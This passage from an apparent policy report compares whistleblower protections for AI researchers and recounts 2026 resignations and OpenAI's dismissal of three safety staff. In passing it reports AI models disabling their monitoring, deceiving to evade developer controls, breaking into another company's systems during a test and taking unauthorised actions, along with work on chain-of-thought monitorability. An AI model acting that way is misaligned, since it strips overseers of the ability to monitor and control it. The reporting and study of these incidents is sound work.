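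Even the rights that survive could cover fewer reports, because a report of lawbreaking requires that a law was broken. The draft's definition of a critical safety incident, unlike SB 53's, leaves out models that use deception to get around their developer's controls. The researcher in the earlier example found that a model had disabled its monitoring and that her company had not told the state. Under the draft, the company might have had no duty to report this, in which case she would have had no breach to disclose.

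Obernolte and Trahan introduced part of the draft as the FRONTIER Act on 23 July. Their announcement, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Representative Jay Obernolte, 2026), describes audits, incident reports and a uniform national standard, but does not mention whistleblowers. According to BillTrack50's summary, the bill would override state laws that create new duties on risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting. It would probably leave state bans on retaliation in place but remove many of the duties whose breach an employee could report. Section 1102.5 also protects reports of federal violations, so how much researchers lost would depend on how closely the new federal duties matched the old state ones.

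LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the bill's referral to committees in July and no later action. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported that at the end of November the industry was still campaigning for a single national rulebook after losing in the Senate and in Connecticut.

Whistleblower groups were early to oppose any deal that exchanged the AI Whistleblower Protection Act for preemption. In a joint letter published by Transparency International U.S. (2025), they backed the Act itself but argued that whistleblowers would have less reason to expect enforcement if the conduct they reported was no longer illegal. The worry is reasonable, although the Act would at least protect warnings about dangers that break no law, which most state laws do not.

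### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, but it appears to have no whistleblower section. The Future of Privacy Forum names only California's and Illinois's laws when it compares the draft federal protections with state protections.

Researchers in New York may not need one, because section 740 of the state's Labor Law is broader than SB 53 in several ways. It protects current and former employees in any industry, and some independent contractors, when they report a violation of law or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. The danger does not have to threaten 50 people. The product engineer in the earlier example, who found that an unreleased model could help someone make a pathogen, would have a good case in a New York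 office, though he had no clear protection in California.

He would normally have to make a good-faith effort to tell his employer before going to a public authority. He could skip this step in some cases, such as when there is an imminent and serious danger or he reasonably expects the company to destroy evidence. If he won, he could get his job back and recover lost pay and legal fees, and punitive damages if the company had acted maliciously. From January he could also report breaches of the RAISE Act as violations of law.

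Illinois's SB 315 explicitly protects AI employees. According to METR, staff responsible for critical safety risks will have much the same rights as under SB 53, and may report to the state's Attorney General or its emergency management agency. SB 315 also amends the state's general whistleblower law to protect employees who disclose a breach of SB 315 in good faith. The amendment doesn't specify who must receive the disclosure, so METR thinks it may cover telling the press or the public, which no comparable American law for AI staff does.

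SB 315 may have little practical effect at first. Few frontier researchers work in Illinois, and although the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, developers do not have to publish a framework under it until 2028. An employee who reports a broken framework commitment in 2027 may therefore be unable to cite a breach of the law. Sayidali and colleagues treat New York as the only state that generally protects warnings about legal dangers, but Illinois's general whistleblower law has also covered substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety since 2025.

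A New York City bill sponsored by the City Council's speaker, Julie Menin, would give whistleblowers part of any fines or penalties recovered from AI companies whose violations they report, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026). The council scheduled a hearing on this and other AI bills for 5 October, with three former researchers due to testify alongside representatives of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed to attend after Menin's office warned that they could face subpoenas.

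Payment would help a whistleblower whose career suffers despite legal protection, but the amounts may be small by this industry's standards. Even a 30% share of a $1 million fine is $300,000, a third of the $900,000 in unvested equity that the researcher in the earlier example would lose by leaving. And a whistleblower would get nothing if the authorities never imposed a fine.

### The EU's Whistleblower Directive

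The EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019, which member states apply through their own laws, protects far more people than the American statutes. It covers employees, former employees, job applicants, trainees, self-employed contractors, shareholders and people who work for suppliers. It also covers colleagues and relatives who might suffer because of a report. It could protect an outside red-teamer whom SB 53 would not.

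The directive provides for reports to be made in three ways:

- Internally, to the employer. Companies with 50 or more workers must have a channel that acknowledges a report within seven days and gives feedback within three months. The directive encourages people to start here if the company can deal with the breach and they do not fear retaliation.
- Externally, to a public authority. Nobody has to report internally first.
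- Publicly, including through the press. This is normally protected only if an external report has produced no appropriate action within three months, or six in justified cases. A person may go public immediately if she has reasonable grounds to believe that there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, that an authority would expose her to retaliation, or that it is unlikely to deal with the breach.

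The directive also reverses the burden of proof. Suppose a researcher in Dublin tells an authority that her company left a failed test out of a risk assessment, and the company dismisses her two months later. Once she shows that she made the report and then suffered harm, the law presumes that the dismissal was retaliation, and the company must prove that it had justified reasons. In California, she would first have to show that the report had probably contributed to her dismissal.

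No contract can waive these rights. Someone who meets the directive's conditions is also not liable for revealing trade secrets if she had reasonable grounds to think revealing them was necessary to expose the breach.

The EU Whistleblower Directive covers only breaches of certain EU laws, which since 2 August 2026 have included the AI Act. A researcher needs reasonable grounds to believe that her information is true and concerns a breach, but she does not have to be right. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and mitigate systemic risks, so a European employee can argue that a badly managed danger is itself a violation. There is less room for that argument under California's SB 53, which mostly requires a company to follow its own framework. Neither law helps much with objections to military contracts, and the AI Act excludes systems used solely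 for military purposes.

The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, opened an online reporting tool in November 2025. People can use it anonymously, in any official EU language, and exchange messages with the office. Until August 2026, someone who used the tool to report an AI Act breach could rely on the directive only if the same conduct also fell under another law the directive covered, such as a product safety or privacy law.

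A researcher in San Francisco may use the tool too, but the directive does not govern her American employment contract. Section 1102.5 may not help, since it covers violations of federal, state and local rules, not European ones. The directive also does not cover researchers in Zurich, because Switzerland is not in the EU.

The EU's Code of Practice, a set of commitments that developers can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act, partly addresses this. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed its safety chapter, but Meta has not. According to METR's summary, signatories promise not to retaliate against employees who give the authorities information about systemic risks, and to tell workers about their whistleblower policy every year. The promise covers information about these risks even when no rule has been broken. But an employee cannot sue under the code, so she would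 have to rely on the AI Office to act on her behalf.

### Britain and Google DeepMind

Britain has left the EU, and its own law, the Public Interest Disclosure Act of 1998, covers a broader range of reports. It protects employees and many other workers, though usually not the genuinely self-employed. The worker must reasonably believe that the disclosure is in the public interest and tends to show one of several kinds of wrongdoing. One kind is that someone's health or safety "has been, is being or is likely to be endangered", even if the danger is legal or outside Britain.

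This definition suits safety researchers quite well, but the word "likely" could be a problem for them. An appeal tribunal has interpreted it as "more probable than not" in another part of the same definition. A researcher who estimates a 1 in 200 chance of a catastrophic attack could not meet that test if it applied to the attack itself. She could argue that exposing people to such a risk already endangers them. That seems the more natural reading, but no British court is known to have applied it to a risk from advanced AI.

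A researcher may report to her employer or to an official body on a government list, which has included members of Parliament since 2014. The conditions for telling a journalist are stricter. She must reasonably believe that the information is substantially true, must not be acting for personal gain, and must act reasonably in the circumstances. She must usually also have raised the matter already, or have good reason to expect retaliation or a cover-up. A disclosure that is itself a crime, such as a leak that breaks the Official Secrets Act, is not protected, so staff who work on classified contracts need to be particularly careful.

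Dismissing an employee for a protected disclosure is automatically unfair, even in her first week. Compensation has no upper limit, and if she applies within seven days of the dismissal, a tribunal can order the company to keep paying her until the case ends. Any agreement is void to the extent that it would prevent a protected disclosure. The DeepMind agreement that Sofia Liguori published includes a lifelong ban on negative opinions. That ban could not lawfully stop her from reporting a danger to a regulator, but it might still restrict an essay arguing that Google should not work for armed forces.

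Some of DeepMind's British employees also had non-compete agreements that barred them from working for rivals for up to a year, Business Insider reported in April 2025. The terms were six months for some developers working on Google's Gemini models and a year for some senior researchers. Google paid employees during this time and said that it used non-competes selectively to protect its legitimate interests.

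British courts enforce noncompete terms if they go no further than is reasonable to protect the employer's business. In California the same terms would generally be void. A year's pay makes resignation affordable, but a researcher who leaves because she thinks a competitor is more careful cannot help that competitor until the year is over, and several generations of models may have appeared by then. The delay also makes her threat to leave less effective. She would probably remain free to join a university, a government institute or a nonprofit that does not compete with Google.

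### The protections compared

Remedies and exceptions vary more than a table can show. SB 315 and the AI Whistleblower Protection Act were not in force in early December 2026.

| Law | Who it protects | What they can report | Who can receive the report | Main remedies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarbanes-Oxley | US employees of listed companies and some contractors' staff | Fraud on investors and breaches of SEC rules | Federal agencies, Congress, managers, internal investigators | Job back, back pay, legal costs |
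| Dodd-Frank | People who report to the SEC, including staff of private companies | Breaches of securities law | The SEC | Job back, double back pay, legal costs; possible award |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (proposed) | Current and former employees and contractors | Breaches of federal law involving AI, poor responses to serious dangers, security lapses | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, managers, internal investigators | Job back, double back pay, compensation |
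| California: section 1102.5 and SB 53 | All employees; extra rights for safety staff | Lawbreaking; for safety staff, also legal catastrophic dangers | Public authorities, managers, colleagues able to act | Job back, lost pay and legal fees; less clear for legal dangers |
| New York: section 740 | Current and former employees, some contractors | Lawbreaking or serious danger to the public | Managers and public bodies, normally after telling the employer | Job back, lost pay, possible punitive damages |
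| Illinois: SB 315 | Employees, with extra rights for safety staff | Breaches of SB 315; for safety staff, also catastrophic dangers | State and federal authorities, managers; perhaps the press for breaches | Job back, lost pay, legal costs |
| EU Whistleblower Directive | Workers, former workers, applicants, contractors, shareholders | Breaches of the AI Act and other listed EU laws | Employer or authority; the public in some cases | Compensation and interim relief under national law; employer must disprove retaliation |
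| UK Public Interest Disclosure Act | Employees and many other workers | Lawbreaking or danger to anyone's health or safety | Employer or listed official body; the press under strict conditions | Uncapped compensation, possible pay until the case ends |

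## Resigning in public in 2026

A researcher who resigns and publishes her opinion of the company doesn't need a whistleblower law to protect her job, and she doesn't have to show that the company broke a rule. Two researchers who did this in the autumn of 2026 had quite different complaints. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September after four months and warned about the whole race to build more powerful AI. David Robinson left OpenAI in October after three and a half years and criticised how it develops and launches its models.

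### Earlier departures

Most of the earlier public resignations were at OpenAI. Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever led its Superalignment team, which studied how people could control AI systems much more capable than themselves, and both resigned in May 2024. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", as Goldman and Kahn (2024) reported in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns*. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist on the team, wrote in *Openness on OpenAI* that the company was splitting up the team and merging it into others. Leike joined Anthropic to continue similar work.

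Daniel Kokotajlo estimated that nearly half of OpenAI's AGI safety staff had left by August 2024, according to Fortune's *Exodus at OpenAI* (2024). In October OpenAI disbanded its AGI Readiness team, and its head, Miles Brundage, resigned after more than six years at the company. Obsolete's *End of an Era* reported that Brundage thought neither OpenAI nor the world was ready for AGI, and that he wanted fewer limits on what he could publish. In 2026 OpenAI replaced Johannes Heidecke with Mia Glaese as head of its safety work, WIRED reported. Heidecke had taken over in 2024, when the previous head left to co-found another company.

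Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, announced on 9 February 2026 that he was leaving and warned that "the world is in peril". Northeast Herald's *'World in peril'* describes a reflective note that referred to poets and warned of several dangers, of which AI was only one. Sharma did not name a specific decision that Anthropic should reverse.

Zoë Hitzig, a researcher at OpenAI, resigned in a New York Times essay that expressed "deep reservations" about the company's plans for advertising in ChatGPT, CNN (2026) reported. She worried that advertising built on what users had told the chatbot about their illnesses, relationships and beliefs could manipulate them. The next month Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics hardware work, resigned over its Pentagon contract, according to *OpenAI robotics leader resigns over concerns about surveillance and autonomous weapons*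 (Goldman, 2026).

### What Coxon alleged

Coxon, who was 27, worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model first learns from huge amounts of data. His job was to make models more capable rather than safer. He announced his resignation on X on 8 September and said he was leaving the industry.

A researcher who resigned from Anthropic wrote of it and OpenAI, his employers over the previous three years, that "neither company is acting responsibly." He accused both of racing towards self-improving superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. *Anthropic researcher resigns* (Nolan, 2026) reports his reasons for criticising each company. He thought that OpenAI's staff had not grasped how much was at stake, and that Anthropic's staff understood the danger but kept going because they trusted no competitor to be as careful.

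In *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Stanciuc (2026) summarises his argument that the companies' safety work is inadequate for the pressure on it, and that private companies should not decide alone whether to build such systems. He did not accuse either company of faking that work. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he was worried about what it might do later: "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners".

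Coxon had not revealed any hidden wrongdoing, although news reports called him a whistleblower. If he had stayed and taken the same complaint to California's attorney general, Section 1102.5 would not have protected him, because racing a competitor is not illegal. SB 53 might not have helped either, because a pretraining researcher may not count as a covered employee, and he would have needed to describe a specific danger from Anthropic's own models.

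### Agreement from serving staff, and objections

Coxon's post had more than 115 million views within about a day. Leike's 2024 post drew 6.1 million, and Sharma's drew roughly 1 million in its first 48 hours, according to *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

Some people who agreed with Coxon still worked at Anthropic. Evan Hubinger, who leads its research on alignment (making AI systems reliably do what people intend), wrote that "Jacob is correct here" and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. He said Anthropic was trying its best but did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote in a personal capacity that more senior employees tended to be more worried. Joe Benton, a safety researcher, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

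Nolan compares Hubinger's figure with a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers, in which the typical respondent gave a 10% chance of human extinction or something similarly severe from losing control of AI. The survey question had no ten-year limit, so Hubinger is more pessimistic than the similar numbers suggest. Nobody can check his figure, which is a personal judgement. His statement about the missing plan is better evidence because he runs the research that would have to produce a plan.

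Gizmodo was understandably baffled by the reaction to what it called "not-at-all breaking news", and noted that Coxon himself did not claim to be revealing secrets. Lichtenberg thinks the timing explains much of the response, because public opinion had turned against data centres earlier in the year. He also cites research on "availability cascades", in which people find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it, whether or not it is true. Coxon's huge audience is therefore not evidence that he was more right than Leike or Sharma.

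Another critic, a columnist for Fortune (2026), complained that posts like Coxon's leave people anxious and unsure what to do. Coxon has since given at least a partial answer. According to CTech, he argues that preventing a global race may eventually require a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities.

Sceptics also suspect that talk of extinction is meant to advertise how powerful the products are. That suspicion is weak in Coxon's case, because he gave up his Anthropic shares and had nothing to gain from a higher valuation there. He still held equity in OpenAI, but he criticised OpenAI at least as harshly. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, the writer Cal Newport calls the replies from people who stayed more shocking than the resignation.

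### The hearing and the bills

Politicians in both American parties reacted within about 48 hours. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, called the risk "scary as hell". Later in September, Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent who had already called for a pause, introduced a bill to ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development. The bill had not become law by early December. In Britain, a Labour MP proposed banning the development of "out-of-control" models.

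President Donald Trump dismissed the fears as a "hoax". In late September he signed an agreement on voluntary safety measures that largely lets the companies police themselves, according to ABC News' *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026).

Coxon's most formal audience was the New York City Council, where he spoke on 5 October. He said that on the current path it was "more likely than not that humanity loses control" of AI. Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind, and Kokotajlo appeared with him. The hearing lasted just over ten hours and had 106 speakers, according to BetaNYC's *NYC Council hearing transcripts*.

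The council's speaker, Julie Menin, then asked each company's representative to put a number on the worst-case risk. Stan (2026) reported in *‘More likely than not that humanity loses control’* that none could. Morgan Dwyer of OpenAI answered that it did not matter whether the chance of catastrophe was 1%, 10% or 20%, because none of these levels was "remotely acceptable". Dwyer added that companies should not train a model unless they can make an extremely strong case that it will stay under human control. Menin called the reply "flippant at best". Dwyer's answer was still more useful than a percentage, because OpenAI's critics can now ask to see that case for each new model.

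The council was considering a proposal to pay whistleblowers a share of fines, as well as bills to let people sue developers over some harms and to require outside validation of some AI systems in the city, The Straits Times reported. Menin also invited current and former employees to come forward "either on the record or confidentially", according to *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight* (Chen, 2026).

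### Robinson's case against trial and error

Robinson had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team. By his account, he was one of the company's longest-serving employees and had led the writing of the safety reports for 12 major launches (The News International, *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*, 2026). His essay appeared in The Atlantic on 3 October.

OpenAI releases a model, looks for problems and improves its safeguards, a method it calls iterative deployment. Robinson called this "trial and error" and argued that it "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures". Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes his further point that the failures grow as the systems become more capable. An early chatbot's mistake might offend somebody, but in July 2026 OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems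 during a test, before any release.

He proposed that AI companies copy nuclear power stations by planning slowly and building in enough layers of protection that one person's mistake cannot cause a disaster. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him as writing, "AI companies don't know how – but other people do." He described his former colleagues as smart, hard-working people who try to make good choices, but thought that rushing from one launch to the next left them too little time to be careful.

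OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers, improving live monitoring of its models, and making sure that the models did not become more capable than it could safely manage. These measures address the kind of failure Robinson described, but not his complaint about pace. OpenAI had better evidence on pace, because in the same week it had shelved the launch of a new Astra model that failed its safety tests.

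Iterative deployment has a reasonable defence. Developers cannot predict everything that millions of users will do with a model, so it is better to learn from small failures while the stakes are low. American nuclear operators also learned from failure, setting up their joint safety institute only after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. But the defence depends on failures staying small, and Robinson doubted that they would.

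### What leavers can say and what it costs them

Coxon and Robinson could speak freely because they gave opinions and relied mostly on public facts. In 2024, OpenAI had dropped its threat to departing employees' equity, and Anthropic had promised not to use non-disparagement clauses against safety concerns. Both men presumably still owed their former employers confidentiality, so Robinson could criticise OpenAI's launches but probably not publish internal messages about them.

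Someone who resigns in public therefore usually has to leave out the most persuasive evidence. Readers must instead decide how far to trust that person, and what the person gave up becomes part of the argument. J. Nathan Matias, a researcher who knows Robinson, made this kind of case for him, writing that when someone so principled and pragmatic decides he cannot solve a problem from inside, others should take notice (Matias, 2026).

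These limits still apply at a public hearing. The federal immunity for disclosing trade secrets to officials covers only confidential disclosures about suspected violations of law. It might protect a former employee who accepted Menin's offer of a confidential conversation, but it would not protect one who read secret test results aloud in the council chamber.

The financial cost of resigning depends heavily on timing. Coxon said Anthropic's employees had to stay for six months before any equity vested, and he left two months short of that. His first shares would have vested around early November, shortly before the company's listing.

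Suppose a researcher receives a grant worth $2.4 million, which vests evenly over four years after a six-month cliff. Each month of service is worth $50,000. If she leaves after four months, she gets nothing, whereas two more months would have brought her $300,000. A colleague with the same grant who leaves after three and a half years keeps $2.1 million and loses the last $300,000. Both could have had another $300,000 by waiting, but the colleague would have had to wait six months for it, and is already rich. (Neither Coxon's nor Robinson's actual holdings are public.)

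People who resign also lose access to information, such as Anthropic's full Risk Reports. In September, Coxon had recent knowledge of both companies' pretraining work, but new models appear every few months, so his knowledge will soon be out of date. Former employees may also lose the anonymous reporting channel that SB 53 guarantees to safety staff.

Resigning does not oblige the company to investigate, reply or pause its plans. The researcher usually cannot sue over losing her job, because she chose to leave. California treats some resignations as dismissals, but under *Turner v. Anheuser-Busch* (1994) the employer must have intentionally created or knowingly permitted conditions so intolerable that a reasonable person would feel forced to quit. Disagreement with the company's strategy is very unlikely to meet that test.

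### Staying or leaving

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Coxon called on other staff to rethink their work. Marks answered by explaining why he stays. In the thread reproduced by The Code, he wrote that developers have methods to "nudge AIs towards better behavior" but none that can robustly align them, and that he works on safety at Anthropic because he hopes to make extinction less likely.

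The best argument for staying is that if a worried safety researcher resigns, her employer will probably train the same model on much the same schedule, with someone less worried in her place. She will also lose access to the most capable models, which she may need for her research, and the chance to object before the company makes a decision. The departures of safety staff from OpenAI in 2024 give this argument some support. Each may have been sensible on its own, but together they left fewer people inside to press for caution.

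But almost anyone at any AI company can justify staying by saying that a worse person would take the job. If everyone accepts that reasoning, people who think the AI race may kill them will all keep contributing to it. Experienced researchers are also scarce, so a company may struggle to replace those who leave. And a respected safety researcher who stays lends the company credibility, even if managers routinely overrule her.

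Whether to resign depends largely on the job. Coxon was helping to make models more capable, so his departure removed some labour from work he thought dangerous, whereas Marks would be withdrawing labour from the attempt to control that danger. Both men could therefore have chosen correctly. The distinction is imperfect, because safety research also makes models easier to sell, and if all the worried pretraining researchers left a company, their work would fall to colleagues who saw no danger. Even so, Marks's argument for staying is much harder for a pretraining researcher to use.

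Where researchers go after resigning also matters. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI and built a competitor, which Coxon now describes as locked in the same race. Leike's move to Anthropic let him continue his research but also strengthened a company competing to build the systems he was worried about. Coxon avoided this by leaving the industry, but that meant no longer working on the problem directly.

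Hubinger and Marks also showed that people can sometimes criticise their employer publicly without resigning. There is no public sign that Anthropic punished them. They had the advantage of being senior and working for a company that openly discusses extinction, and they were replying to a post that was already widely read. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers later that autumn, which is a reason not to assume that every employer would be as tolerant.

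### Attention and company decisions

Coxon was little known, but within days of his post Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk all said that AI development needed to slow down. Anthropic and OpenAI had already endorsed *Pacing the Frontier* in July, and Nolan reports that both had taken steps to pause training while they investigated their models' unauthorised actions. On the day Coxon resigned, however, OpenAI told reporters that it had begun training a significantly more powerful model on 28 August. His post may have made it easier for executives to call for a slowdown, but the unauthorised actions gave them a reason to do so without it.

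The effects of the earlier resignations are equally uncertain. OpenAI's board set up a safety committee eleven days after Leike published his criticism, and that committee's successor can now halt releases. But OpenAI was also dealing with the scandal over its exit agreements that month, so the committee can't be credited to his criticism alone. Fifteen days after Sharma's warning, Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause. Hitzig made the most specific objection of the three, but OpenAI is not publicly known to have changed its advertising plans because of it.

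OpenAI shelved its Astra launch before Robinson's essay appeared, so the essay cannot have caused that decision. It may still prove useful in a lawsuit that California's attorney general filed against OpenAI in November. The suit alleges that the company tested advanced models without adequate safeguards, which is close to what Robinson had written six weeks earlier. If the case goes ahead, the state could call him as a witness. A private confidentiality agreement does not normally excuse anyone from testifying, so he might be able to give the evidence he had to leave out of his essay, although a judge can keep trade secrets out of public view.

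## OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

Two days before Robinson's essay appeared, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three of its safety staff: Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI said they had mishandled sensitive information. Korbak and Balesni had worked closely with outside safety organisations, which they said was part of their jobs. American whistleblower law gives such work little protection.

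### OpenAI's account

Korbak and Balesni had both worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face hack. OpenAI let METR and another safety organisation, Redwood Research, examine its internal records for six days, and Korbak was METR's technical contact. Korbak and Balesni also studied chain-of-thought monitorability, or how well people can detect misbehaviour by reading the reasoning a model writes out as it works. Korbak had helped investigate why monitorability had dropped in OpenAI's Astra models, and Balesni was working on commitments between companies to keep their models monitorable. Wang co-led work on safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

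In its first statement, OpenAI accused the three of mishandling sensitive information "outside established company procedures" (Forlini, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026). After they published a letter on 8 October, the company replied that a "thorough investigation" had found violations of "clear policies" (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026). OpenAI denied that the dismissals had anything to do with "safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). It told Huo that the three had violated policies more than once, and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator.

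OpenAI did not describe the violations. Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* that the company reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and saw that their conversations with Ryan Greenblatt, who worked at Redwood at the time, used the disappearing-messages setting of Signal, a messaging app. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), OpenAI suspected them of leaking model designs to an outside expert.

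Disappearing messages are weak evidence of a leak, because people who worry about hackers often use them routinely. But they make it harder for the researchers to prove what they sent, and an employer has good reason to want a record of conversations about its unreleased models. California generally forbids employers to demand access to employees' personal messages. It makes an exception for messages the employer reasonably believes are relevant to a misconduct investigation, so the phone checks may have been lawful.

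### The researchers' account

Each of the three described a different conversation with the company:

- **Korbak** wrote that OpenAI told him it was dismissing him because of how he had communicated with METR. It gave him no details and put nothing in writing. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote.
- **Balesni** wrote that OpenAI said it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as a suggestion that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied.
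- **Wang** wrote that OpenAI's stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. She had been given access for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it, but it had not done so.

In their joint letter, Korbak and colleagues add that the executive's emails appeared in Wang's inbox among her own. She opened a sensitive one by accident, told the executive within minutes and asked IT again to remove her access. If that is the whole story, dismissing her was harsh. Her account of the email does not involve outside evaluators, so OpenAI may have had separate reasons for dismissing each person.

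In the letter, the three also deny leaking information to The Information, a technology news site, for an article on 1 September about a new Astra technique that might make models harder to monitor. They argue that they had no motive, because the article undermined their own efforts to get companies to limit such designs. They had also heard rumours about a shared board-level memo, but OpenAI had never raised it with them.

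Both sides agree that Korbak and Balesni dealt with outside organisations and that OpenAI gave information handling as its reason for the dismissals. They disagree about most of the rest:

| | OpenAI | The researchers |
|---|---|---|
| The rules | Clear policies | Policies for the Hugging Face investigation were still being written |
| Their conduct | Several violations, some unrelated to the evaluator | Work within their mandates; no confidential information shared outside |
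| The reason for dismissal | A breach of trust | A pretext for punishing safety work |

The two accounts of the rules could both be accurate. OpenAI may have had a clear general policy against sharing confidential information without approval, but never settled whether making Korbak METR's technical contact counted as approval. Balesni says he checked with his managers and removed sensitive details before sharing material. His managers have not publicly confirmed or denied this.

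OpenAI did not link the dismissals to METR when it spoke to Forlini. But it told Huo that the mishandling "went beyond" work with an evaluator, in Huo's paraphrase, which suggests that this work was part of the complaint. METR declined to comment. The public does not know what information the researchers shared, who received it, or whether colleagues who did the same kept their jobs.

### The letter's requests and the response

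Korbak and colleagues addressed their letter to three bodies that oversee or advise on safety at OpenAI, including the committee that can halt a release. They did not ask for their jobs back. They made three requests:

- OpenAI should keep the promise Altman made on 12 September to give independent evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, and should not use the dismissals as an excuse to end its work with METR.
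- It should keep its most advanced models monitorable. While safety depends on monitoring, it should not go ahead with developments that make monitoring harder.
- It should publicly reaffirm that staff can raise concerns inside and outside the company, and set out clearly how they may work with outside safety organisations.

OpenAI said it agreed with the recommendations and remained committed to bringing in outside evaluators. It also gave Huo an internal memo in which an unnamed research leader wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." But agreeing in principle is easier than acting on the recommendations. The request on monitorability could require OpenAI to give up a more capable design, and a general commitment to openness does not specify which documents a researcher may send to METR.

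On 29 October, twenty House Democrats led by Greg Casar of Texas sent Altman 11 sets of questions to answer by 13 November. According to Constantin, they asked what the three had shared, with whom and why it justified dismissal, and whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups. They also wanted Altman to promise not to dismiss whistleblowers who share safety information. A letter from individual members of Congress cannot compel a company to answer.

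The lawmakers also cited a New York Times report that, months before the Hugging Face hack, two OpenAI employees had warned executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives reportedly replied that testing had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. These reports do not identify either employee as one of the three researchers OpenAI later dismissed.

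OpenAI has taken some steps on the underlying safety problem. The lawmakers noted in their letter that the company had paused training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, and asked it to continue the pause until independent oversight was in place. OpenAI announced the same day that its new monitors flagged the Hugging Face breach more than 30 hours ahead when it replayed the hack. This is encouraging, though an incident the designers already know about is easier to catch than a new one.

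*OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) describes two other official inquiries. California's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in the week of the dismissals, and the Federal Trade Commission opened an investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic. Both concern AI incidents or safety practices, as does the lawsuit California filed in November. The researchers could be useful witnesses in any of these, but a report they make now cannot have caused their dismissals in October.

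The researchers have time to sue over the dismissals themselves. California generally allows three years for a claim under section 1102.5 of its Labor Code, and two for a claim that a dismissal violated public policy.

### Whether the law protects talking to an evaluator

The three were probably covered employees under SB 53. Korbak and Balesni investigated a serious incident and studied how to detect dangerous behaviour in models. Wang's case is slightly less certain because Forlini describes her as a program manager, but she co-led work on safety cases, which helps assess risk.

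Being covered does not protect everything they said or sent. Neither SB 53 nor section 1102.5 lists private evaluators among the people who can receive a protected report. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI, whom Nolan quotes, knew of no law that protects disclosures to outside safety organisations and thought there probably shouldn't be one. (Illinois's new law may become a partial exception in January 2027 if courts read it as protecting disclosures to anyone.)

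A lawyer for Korbak might argue that METR was carrying out OpenAI's own investigation, so telling METR was like telling the company. This is a sensible argument that he had permission, but it is weaker as a whistleblowing claim because the statutes refer to a colleague with authority to investigate, and METR's staff are not OpenAI employees.

The subject of the communication is a separate problem, because the researchers mostly describe their exchanges with outsiders as ordinary collaboration, not as warnings of lawbreaking or catastrophe. A researcher who answers METR's technical questions may be doing valuable safety work without reporting anything in the legal sense.

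Their conversations inside OpenAI are more likely to be legally protected. Balesni says he discussed monitorability with board members and senior executives. If he told an executive that a model was becoming dangerously hard to monitor, that could be a protected report under SB 53. If he also reasonably believed that the company was breaking its published safety framework, section 1102.5 could apply too. A general argument that the industry should preserve monitorability would probably not be protected.

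Section 1102.5 also covers reports that an employer expects an employee to make, so it could apply even if the researchers had told the attorney general nothing, provided OpenAI dismissed them for fear of what they might say. The subpoena came in the same week as the dismissals, but no public evidence connects them.

### How a court would treat mixed motives

In a hypothetical case, a safety researcher warns her manager on 1 September that a model poses a specific catastrophic danger. On 10 September she sends an evaluator an internal chart without permission. The company dismisses her on 1 October, citing the chart.

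She must first show that her warning probably contributed to the dismissal. The timing would help, as would an email calling her a troublemaker or evidence that the company began searching her messages only after the warning. California's Supreme Court held in *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes* (2022) that an employee does not have to prove the employer's stated reason was false. This helps her because the company's complaint about the chart is partly true.

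The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed her for the chart alone. It would struggle to prove this if it had given only a written warning to two engineers who sent similar charts to a supplier, but it would probably win if it had dismissed them both, even if her manager was also glad to see her go.

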